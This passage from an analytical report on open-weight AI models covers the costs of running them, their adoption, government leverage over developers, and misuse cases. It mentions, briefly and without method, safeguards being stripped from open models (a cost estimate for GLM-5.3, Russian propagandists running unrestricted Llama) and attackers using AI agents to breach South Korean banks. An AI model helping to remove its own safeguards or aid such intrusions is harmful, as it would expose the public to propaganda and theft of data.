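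Mozilla's figures give a rough idea of what that would mean in practice. If the length of task that closed models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, then *t* months after the last improvement in open models, the best closed model could handle tasks longer than the best open model could by a factor of

*R* = 2^((3 + *t*)/5.5).

| Months without a better open model | Lag | Task length of best closed model relative to best open one |
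|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 9 months | 3.1 times |
| 12 | 15 months | 6.6 times |
| 24 | 27 months | 30 times |

After a year, if the best open model could complete a task that takes a human expert 12 hours, the best closed model could complete one that takes about 80 hours, or two working weeks. By then, an opposition party that relied on the open model to contest a government's legal or technical work would be at a serious disadvantage. This would happen sooner if AI progress sped up.

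The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the stock of released weights would not improve. American or European companies with enough chips could keep improving the last Chinese weights through post-training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, if the licences allowed it. This would probably work for a while, but eventually they would need a better base model, and someone would have to pay to train one. The existing weights would also remain useful for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as translating routine documents.

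### Who could replace the Chinese developers

American companies are the most obvious replacement for Chinese open developers. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. If American open developers kept the same distance from the frontier, they would reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level in late February 2027. The best open model would then no longer be Chinese, and the lag between open models and the frontier would level off at about six months instead of growing as the table shows.

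Amazon would join other American companies that have published open models, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. In October 2026 Meta released one that it called the strongest in America, according to a headline from 财新网 (2026), a Chinese business news site. But American developers have weaker reasons to publish than Chinese developers do. They can get more chips, so they have less need for other companies to serve their models, and most of them also sell closed models that a good open one would compete with. Chinese competition may be part of why American developers publish at all, so they might publish less if it ended.

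The French company Mistral has released open-weight models since 2023. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, about a quarter of Kimi K3's total. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can simply order Mistral to keep its weights secret, although the US controls exports of the Nvidia chips it trains on. The Swiss public consortium has shown that a small state can train an open model with public money, but not that it can stay near the frontier, which would take far more compute.

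Chinese developers might also try to leave the country. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Within two weeks several Chinese ministries were investigating. The state planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and by August Manus had declared itself independent again. Under the October announcement, companies must also register any transfer of listed technology to foreign owners. Beijing would probably treat an attempt to move Moonshot abroad at least as severely. Individual researchers could still leave and take what they know, though China has extended travel restrictions to leading AI staff at private firms.

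A Chinese ban would therefore make the remaining supply of new open models depend heavily on the US government. A president could ask Amazon and Meta to delay their next open models, as officials asked OpenAI to delay a closed one in June, and there would be no new Kimi model to use instead. While companies in both countries publish open models, each government's restrictions mostly hurt its own developers and leave the other country's models available. Open weights limit a US president partly because China allows their release, and if China stopped, that limit would depend mainly on American companies continuing to publish them.

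Both governments could also stop releases at about the same time. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story. Neither is known to have proposed limits on open weights in those talks. Even without an agreement, a serious attack using an open model could frighten each into acting separately. New open models would then have to come from places with much less compute, such as Paris and Zurich.

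## Who can run open models and who profits from them

An opposition party gains little from a published model that it cannot run. The largest open models need machines that cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, so most people can use them only through a company that owns such machines. Smaller models run on a laptop or even a phone, but they are further behind the frontier.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

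While a model is running, its weights normally sit in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need about 1.4 terabytes of this memory at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them would only just hold the weights. K3's mixture-of-experts design uses only some of the weights for each token, which reduces computation but not memory use, because each token may need different weights.

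In practice, ten chips are too few. According to SGLang, a project that develops software for running models, K3 keeps some parts at higher precision. The published files total 1.56 terabytes, and the chips also need room for the text of each conversation. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so the smallest practical system has two servers, with sixteen chips in total.

Newer chips have more memory. The software project vLLM recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the Moonshot AI model, and several servers for "real production traffic". In mid-2026, British retailer Scan's listing *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System* priced a server with eight similar chips at £540,000, on pre-order with no delivery date. Servermall's *NVIDIA DGX B300* lists a comparable machine from another manufacturer at about €1.01 million before tax. A national newspaper or a large law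 firm could afford such a server, but a small campaign group could not.

### From one copy to thousands of agents

A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page how K3 performed on sixteen H200s. With a single request, it wrote 16.8 tokens, or about 12 words, per second. With 54 requests at once, it wrote 147 tokens per second in total, or 2.7 per request. The system had enough memory for about 309,000 tokens of conversation, less than a third of what K3 can read at one time. Split equally among 54 agents, that would be about 5,700 tokens each, too little for work on a large program or a long court file.

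At that pace, a thousand agents would need about 19 such systems, or just over 300 chips. This estimate is probably too high for a well-run data centre, because total output was still rising at 54 requests and newer chips would be much faster. Even so, Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for serving customers, according to the hosting company Northflank. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts the cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips at up to $8.8 million.

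The largest AI companies work on a much larger scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That would buy about 1,100 of those racks. One copy of K3 can answer a small organisation's questions, but testing every program on a large network for flaws would take many copies.

Buying a machine is also a poor bargain for anyone who would use it lightly. The sixteen chips in the user's test would generate about 12.7 million tokens a day if they ran day and night. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, or about $190 for that output. Even with the charge for input, a year's bill would probably be far less than the price of the hardware. Owning the chips therefore makes sense only for an organisation that keeps them very busy or cares a great deal about independence and privacy.

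### What runs on ordinary computers

A model with 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good laptop. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the models home users can run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 trail the frontier by less than a year. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

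Models that run on phones are further behind. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of short programming problems, according to the investor Tunguz in *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*. The phone model took 23 months to catch up.

| Hardware | Approximate price | What it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | An ordinary phone's price | A model close to the frontier of two years earlier on a simple coding test |
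| Computer with a top gaming card | Under $2,500 for the card | Models up to about 40 billion parameters, 6 to 12 months behind on benchmarks |
| Server with eight B300 chips | £540,000 or more | Kimi K3 for a small group |
| Rack of 72 chips | Up to $8.8 million | Kimi K3 for many users or agents |

A model on a laptop can translate documents, summarise leaked files or help draft a complaint, and no company can see the work or stop it. A journalist with a confidential source may prefer such a model to a better one in someone else's data centre.

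### How widely developers use open models

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey that the company ran with Mozilla in May 2026. Of the 1,494 developers surveyed, all of whom were adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

Among developers who used open models, 51% had released a product built on one to real users, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap is smaller among all respondents, at about 40% for open models and 45% for closed ones, because more developers used open models.

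Developers who had trouble with open models mostly blamed deployment, maintenance and the cost of infrastructure, and seldom the models' performance. Large companies were much more likely than small ones to have closed models in production (73% versus 54%), but only slightly more likely to have open ones (57% versus 53%). SlashData infers that money alone won't solve the problem and that open models need better hosting and tools. Large companies may instead favor closed models because they can afford them and prefer to leave maintenance to the vendor.

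Use is harder to measure than adoption. Mozilla says open models account for roughly a third of the world's AI work but 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, citing the same Mozilla report, puts their share of usage at 20% of tokens. According to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla's analysis drew on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Its data would not include requests sent directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, or anything run on a private server, so either usage figure could be far from the true share of all AI use.

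Download counts are also a poor guide to how much a model is used. Carey reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded 942 million times by February 2026, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama. But one company's software may download the same file thousands of times, while another company may serve millions of people with a model it downloaded once.

### What the House committees found

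The House committees' November 2026 report, which also covered distillation, followed a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. The committees used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as case studies.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

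Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

This case shows why the committees found Chinese models so hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner point out that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that the Hugging Face library had more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. When a company pays the developer nothing, investigators also have no payment to trace.

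The committees treat this as a security problem, and compare the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. The same features would make it harder for a president to suppress a model, though less so when large companies are the ones using it. All three companies gave the committees documents and briefings, and they would presumably obey an order to stop using a model.

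DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

The committees also recommended an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models a product uses and where they came from. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes this as one of twelve proposals. Another would ban Chinese models in federal contract work and in high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. The list would help a hospital find out whether its software relied on an unsafe model. The government could also use it to identify which companies to contact if it wanted a model removed.

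### Where the money goes

Mozilla's figures imply that if open models do a third of the work for 4% of the revenue, closed models earn about twelve times as much per unit of work. If open models do 20% of the work, closed models earn about six times as much. Carey cites a Linux Foundation analysis which found that closed models cost roughly six times as much per call at similar performance, so the 20% share fits the price difference fairly well.

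Most of the benefit of open models therefore seems to go to the businesses that use them. According to Mozilla, the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running AI by 73% after it moved to open models. Hosting companies and chipmakers profit too, as do some American companies that help Chinese developers. The House report cites a *Forbes* estimate that US data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

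Developers have started to ask for a share of what hosts earn from their models. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. An organisation that uses K3 only internally, such as a newspaper or a ministry with its own servers, needs no agreement, however large it is.

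### Whether openness leaves power concentrated

*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, *Nature*, 2024) makes the best-known case against expecting much from open models. It accepts that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a model, but finds that a few large companies dominate most of the other things AI needs, including data, the labour of preparing it, development software and computing power. Meta and Google created the main software frameworks for building models, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips and the proprietary software that programs them. When outsiders improve an open model, these companies can use the improvements in their own products. The paper concludes that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI.

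Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, point out that Android is open source, yet Google keeps a great deal of control over it and the mobile market is still concentrated. They think a few companies may likewise dominate the services around AI models, even if the models themselves become a cheap commodity.

By 2026 a version of this had happened with harnesses, the software that connects a model to a user's files, tools and past conversations. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), argues that power is moving from models to harnesses, and that the big laboratories are closing theirs. He compares their customers to farmers who own a tractor but not the keys to its software. Mozilla promotes open software and so has an interest in this argument, but the argument is reasonable, because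 someone who can replace the model but not several years of stored work will find it hard to leave.

The main reply to Widder and her co-authors is that concentration matters less when customers can go elsewhere.

Open models have probably made AI cheaper. The price of work at the level of GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla attributes most of this fall to open weights, which seems too generous. Some of it would have happened even if every model had stayed closed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributed this to better hardware and algorithms as well as economic forces.

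The evidence that customers can leave is better. Half the developers in the survey already used both open and closed models, and DoorDash could switch models for most of its uses almost at once. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that markets stay open when people can easily swap one component for another, whatever licence each carries. A closed developer that raises its prices or refuses a customer now risks losing business to an open model available from several hosts.

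Being able to move between hosts protects users better against companies than against governments. An American charity that moves its work from Anthropic to Kimi K3 on an American cloud still relies on a company under the same president. Moving protects the charity from the president only if it can use a host in another country or run the model itself.

### Countries without a frontier developer

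Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model, and they learned in June 2026 that the US government could cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. There is little public evidence of what their governments did in response. The outage lasted nineteen days, less time than it takes to order and receive a large server, and older closed models were still available. While the models were offline, *Mozilla President* (Surman, 2026) promoted an open-source "rebel alliance" against the big technology companies, but this was newspaper-style commentary, not a government decision.

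Many governments already wanted more independence before June. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict the processing of critical work abroad. Canada has committed $890 million to a national AI supercomputer, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Current AI, a partnership that came out of the 2025 Paris summit, announced plans in summer 2026 to build a complete AI product from only open components. O'Reilly reports that the French government, technology companies and foundations have committed $2.5 billion to the partnership over five years, of which about $400 million is available so far.

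These sums are small beside Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute, but they are easily enough to run an open model like Kimi K3, even for a government that cannot afford to train one. A 72-chip rack would cost about 1% of what Canada has committed.

A country running an open model on its own servers would still have had a working model under an order like the June directive. It could have used GLM-5.2 in June and K3 from late July. A copy on an American company's servers in Frankfurt would have been less secure, because the US government can give orders to that company.

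Even if the country ran its own copy, it would still need American chips to expand or replace its machines. It would also need new models from China, where officials have drafted rules that could limit future releases. But it would have more time to react to losing either of these than to losing an API, which can stop working in an afternoon.

The independence that open models offer also goes first to whoever controls the servers. If the state owns the only large AI centre in a small country, ministers gain a model that no foreign government can switch off, but newspapers and opposition parties may have to ask those ministers for access. To avoid this, a country would need several independent hosts, such as universities and private companies, and rules that stop officials from choosing the hosts' customers.

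### Where a government could still apply pressure

Cloud companies are the easiest target, because there are few of them and the cost of hardware pushes users of large models towards them. The hosting order that officials considered in 2025 would have affected them directly, but a threat alone could be enough to sway some companies. OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested Washington could put pressure on companies that use Chinese AI, and that he compared the models to counterfeit goods.

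Pressuring model libraries would achieve less. Removing a model from Hugging Face would mainly deter casual users, and Alibaba runs a similar library, ModelScope, in China. Someone who already had Kimi K3 could send all 1.56 terabytes to another user in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. By Krikorian's count, Hugging Face holds two million open models, many of which run on a laptop, so he argues that open AI could not be shut down from any single point.

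Chips are a slower but stronger point of control. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July, the chips vLLM supported were Nvidia's and AMD's, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Both companies are American, so Washington can limit how many people abroad run the largest models by limiting chip sales, even when the weights are free. It could also require domestic sellers to report who buys servers with eight or more advanced chips, which would reveal many of the organisations able to run K3 privately.

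The same approach would work poorly against small models, which can run on gaming cards and laptops. So many people own these devices and use them for ordinary purposes that a government would have to regulate much of the consumer computer market to control what people run on them.

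## Case reports: how governments and attackers have used open models

In February 2026 the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. The department had already built Claude into its classified systems. It mostly switched to other closed models, even though the developer of an open model has no say in how a government uses it once the government has the weights.

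### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Claude was the first large AI model on the military's classified networks. The military used it partly through the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform owned by the software company Palantir. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. But the Defense Department wanted its software available for "all lawful purposes", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

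*The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes how the disagreement escalated. In January, American forces reportedly used Claude through Palantir during an operation in Venezuela, and journalists learned of it in mid-February. The Pentagon then gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that lets the government direct private production. Anthropic kept its two limits, after which President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk.

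OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement that night. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the terms prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). These limits sound much like Anthropic's. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* infers that the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a vendor's power to interpret them and withdraw its service. That is plausible, although OpenAI's wording may also have restricted the military less.

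The courts have split over the designation. A federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument is much weaker for open-weight models, because a developer could hide something in a model before release but could not change the government's copy afterwards.

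### Why the Pentagon did not simply use gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that these models had "already resolved the governance problem at its source", because a government agency could run them on isolated machines without any relationship with OpenAI.

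An agency could also remove a model's refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner estimate that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. A defence ministry could presumably do the same to gpt-oss, and no contract would prevent it.

The legal argument is sound, but the Pentagon had this option for six months before the deadline and still kept bargaining with closed developers. The most likely reason is that their models were more capable. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model performed close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. By the February deadline, that level of performance was ten months old. The better open models were Chinese, and officials who would soon remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies were unlikely to put one on a classified network.

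The Pentagon tried to get similar freedom by contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Intercept* obtained the document through a lawsuit that asked only for final contracts. OpenAI says it was a draft and that the company rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Either way, the request shows that officials wanted a frontier model that would refuse as rarely as an older model they could have retrained themselves.

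Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that by September about 90% of the department's classified work had moved off Claude. He said military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Both are closed models, as are the three that *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) names on the department's unclassified portal. In October, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

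Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) relays reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. If so, the executive branch still preferred Anthropic's best hacking model to any open model it could have controlled completely, even though it had blacklisted the company for limiting how the government could use its models.

### The open models US agencies have adopted

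The Pentagon wants open models. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Several of them, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, had already published open models, and Reflection planned to. Michael described open source as "a new effort here at the department". But the announcement gave no deployment dates, and some of the companies were still negotiating details.

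Reflection, a New York startup, had not yet released a frontier open-weight model when it signed, according to *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (Axios, 2026). Its first, Beam, appeared in October. Beam matched GLM-5.2 in the company's own tests, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). CAISI had matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model from December 2025. If both comparisons are right, Beam was about ten months behind the frontier when Reflection released its weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). Amazon's Ergo, published in December, would narrow that gap to about six months.

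Palantir plans to bring Nvidia's Nemotron models to government systems not connected to outside networks. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* promises that agencies will train the models on their own data and own the resulting weights. Owning the weights would remove Nvidia's veto over how an agency uses its model, but the agency would still depend on Palantir, whose software would connect the model to the agency's data. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns Maven even though taxpayers paid to develop it.

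Meta's Llama has been available to the government for longer. In November 2024 Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for planning operations and analysing intelligence, available only inside controlled government systems. An advertisement showed it advising on which bombs to use against a building. Weapons experts told *The Intercept* that the advice was worthless. Federal agencies can also get ordinary Llama models through the government's central purchasing agency. How the government uses these models is harder to document, and there is little public evidence that any open model has directed a US military operation.

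A small model can be good enough for some military tasks. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents. They compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, with each model at three levels of reasoning effort. The small model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

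Some of those ties are weak evidence of equality. The small model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber test at medium effort, but with only 142 questions the difference was not statistically significant. It made about 69% more errors on battlefield medicine at high effort, one of its two clear losses. The developers sell the product, wrote the tests and keep them secret. Their best argument, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that a soldier who has lost the link to a data centre can still use a model on a laptop but can't use GPT-5.

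Better weights alone would not close the remaining gap. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the lack of agents and programming access on the Pentagon's portal, not to the models.

Open models may have helped the Pentagon more as leverage in negotiations with vendors than through actual use. A department that can fall back on its own copy of a model, even an older one, can more easily reject a vendor's terms. No public record shows how much this mattered in the negotiations with OpenAI, Google or xAI, and having several closed vendors to choose from probably mattered more.

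### Military and police use in China

Chinese military researchers have had stronger reasons to use open models, since American developers would refuse to sell to them. In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Six researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built it by training an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wrote that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not say how they measured this or whether ChatBIT was in service.

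Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but a foreign army's researchers used the model to build ChatBIT and published a paper about it. Meta called the project unauthorised but had no way to switch ChatBIT off. Within days, it announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. ChatBIT was probably of little military use, and Meta dismissed the model behind it as outdated, but the case clearly shows that Meta could not control how its model was used.

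Reuters found other Chinese papers based on Llama. Researchers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to work on strategies for jamming an enemy's electronics from the air. Another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing", which means processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions. The paper is not evidence that police stations use the system.

China's own open models have since displaced Llama in this record. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed procurement notices, patents and research papers, and found DeepSeek in a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year but Alibaba's Qwen in only one. The state arms company Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.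 Reuters could not establish whether all of the products existed, and tenders and exhibitions do not prove that the military uses them.

The clearest examples of government use are in ordinary administration. In February 2025 the government of Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek to help with tasks such as checking documents and directing residents' requests. A secret police force run by AI would be a far more extreme use, but it would involve some of the same office work, and an executive that automates that work needs fewer people who might refuse an order.

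Open weights probably add less to Beijing's control over how AI is used than to Washington's, because Chinese officials can give orders to DeepSeek and Alibaba whether or not those companies publish their models. Publication mainly saves each army unit or police bureau from having to arrange access with the developer.

### Surveillance and propaganda tools

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described a group of accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to write sales material and repair code for a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to collect posts from X, Facebook and other platforms and send Chinese authorities reports on protests in Western countries. It appeared to run on one of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI could not confirm that the tool worked or that any security service received its reports. It closed the accounts, which ended the group's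 use of them for programming help but did not affect the model inside the tool.

CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network, shows more plainly what open weights can add. It runs websites that imitate local news outlets and publish false stories about Ukraine and Western politicians. In 2024 the security company Recorded Future found signs, including instructions to the model left in published text, that CopyCop was rewriting real articles with OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that the network had switched to versions of Llama 3, which it ran on its own machines with the safeguards removed. The network had set up more than 300 new websites that year. Recorded Future links it to Russian military intelligence.

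Unlike ChatBIT, CopyCop was certainly in use. Its operators could already write propaganda with OpenAI's models, so switching to Llama gave them independence from OpenAI rather than a new ability. OpenAI could have closed their accounts at any time, but nobody can revoke a copy of Llama on a server in Moscow. None of this shows how many readers believed the stories, and 300 websites can have a very small audience.

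### Journalists, opposition groups and courts

There is much less evidence of open models helping people outside the state to check a government. The best-established use is transcription. OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in 2022, and the Danish newspaper Zetland used it to build Good Tape, a transcription service for journalists. Whisper also runs on a laptop, so a reporter can transcribe a confidential interview without uploading the recording. This is a real but modest gain in independence, and transcription is a task with a performance ceiling.

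Two well-known experiments by opposition groups relied on closed services. In December 2023, the party of Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, Imran Khan, used ElevenLabs software to produce a speech in a copy of his voice. In early 2024, the exiled Belarusian opposition presented an AI "candidate" that used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions. Its creators pointed out that the candidate could not be arrested. OpenAI could still have switched it off, though it evidently did not want to.

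There seems to be no well-documented case of a court or opposition party using an open model to defeat an executive in a dispute it would otherwise have lost, so the mutual check that Davidson and colleagues describe is still mostly a prediction. It may be too early to expect such a case, since models that could do days of legal or technical work have been downloadable for only a few months. Most opposition groups in democracies can also buy access to a better closed model, and have little reason to run an open one themselves until someone cuts off that access.

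### The attacks on South Korean banks

The most damaging reported use of an open model in 2026 was in a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions, the first of which came to light on September 30. Victims included Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. By October 6, attackers had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The records included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories.

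*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings of CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The attacker used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automates security testing. GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 also appeared in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents.

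Because Grok is a closed model, it is hard to say how much open weights contributed. It is also unclear whether the attacker ran DeepSeek on private machines or rented it from a company that could have noticed and stopped the activity. If the attacker rented it, the incident was partly a failure of monitoring, and a ban on downloads would not have prevented it. The attacker's identity is uncertain too. Jun (2026), in *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims*, notes that some attacks came through North Korean internet addresses, which do not prove who was responsible. The attacks had affected 20 firms by October 28, and one of them, Daishin Securities, had lost the data of 38,490 customers.

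President Lee Jae Myung said on October 6 that AI had made it possible to hack easily, "even without specialized skills". CNA's *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (2026) reports that the police opened a full-scale investigation. The financial regulator reviewed 555 firms and found security deficiencies at 130. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that the regulator also planned to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security.

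Officials also considered relaxing the rules that make banks keep their internal networks separate from the internet, so that banks could use AI for defence. A bank that ran an open model on its own servers could get some of that benefit while keeping its networks separate.

These measures were aimed at weak defences. By late October the government was not known to have proposed a ban on open models or broad new surveillance of the public, the responses predicted by the argument that misuse strengthens the executive. But the losses were small compared with the billions of dollars in damage that Alexander expects to cause a panic. In Washington, the House committees called the attacks "an early warning" in their November case against Chinese models. A government can use an attack abroad to justify restrictions at home, even if the country attacked chose a milder response.

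### Why the known cases are a poor guide to who gains more

States account for most of the cases above, but this does not show that states gain more from open models, because some uses are more likely to become public than others. OpenAI learned of the Llama-based surveillance tool only because its makers asked ChatGPT to help fix the code. A more careful group that used open models for everything would never have appeared in a developer's threat report. Chinese researchers publish papers partly to advance their careers, and arms companies advertise. Banks have to tell customers about stolen data, but a newspaper that used a private model to search leaked files would have good reason not to disclose it.

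Governments also keep much of their use secret. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026), from Senator Warren's office, complained that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it used AI tools. Nobody outside a few governments can count the agencies that run open models on classified systems, let alone tell how often those models affect a decision.

The ChatBIT case is enough to show that a licence does not stop an army from using a model, and the CopyCop case is enough to show that closing accounts does not stop a propagandist who can switch to another model. Who gains more from open weights depends on what each user would have done without them. The Pentagon would have lost little, because several closed vendors were competing for its contracts. The Korean attacker also had an alternative, Grok. Open weights matter most to people whom every closed developer would turn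 away, such as Chinese military researchers and Russian propagandists. Dissidents could join that group if a president ordered American companies to stop serving them.
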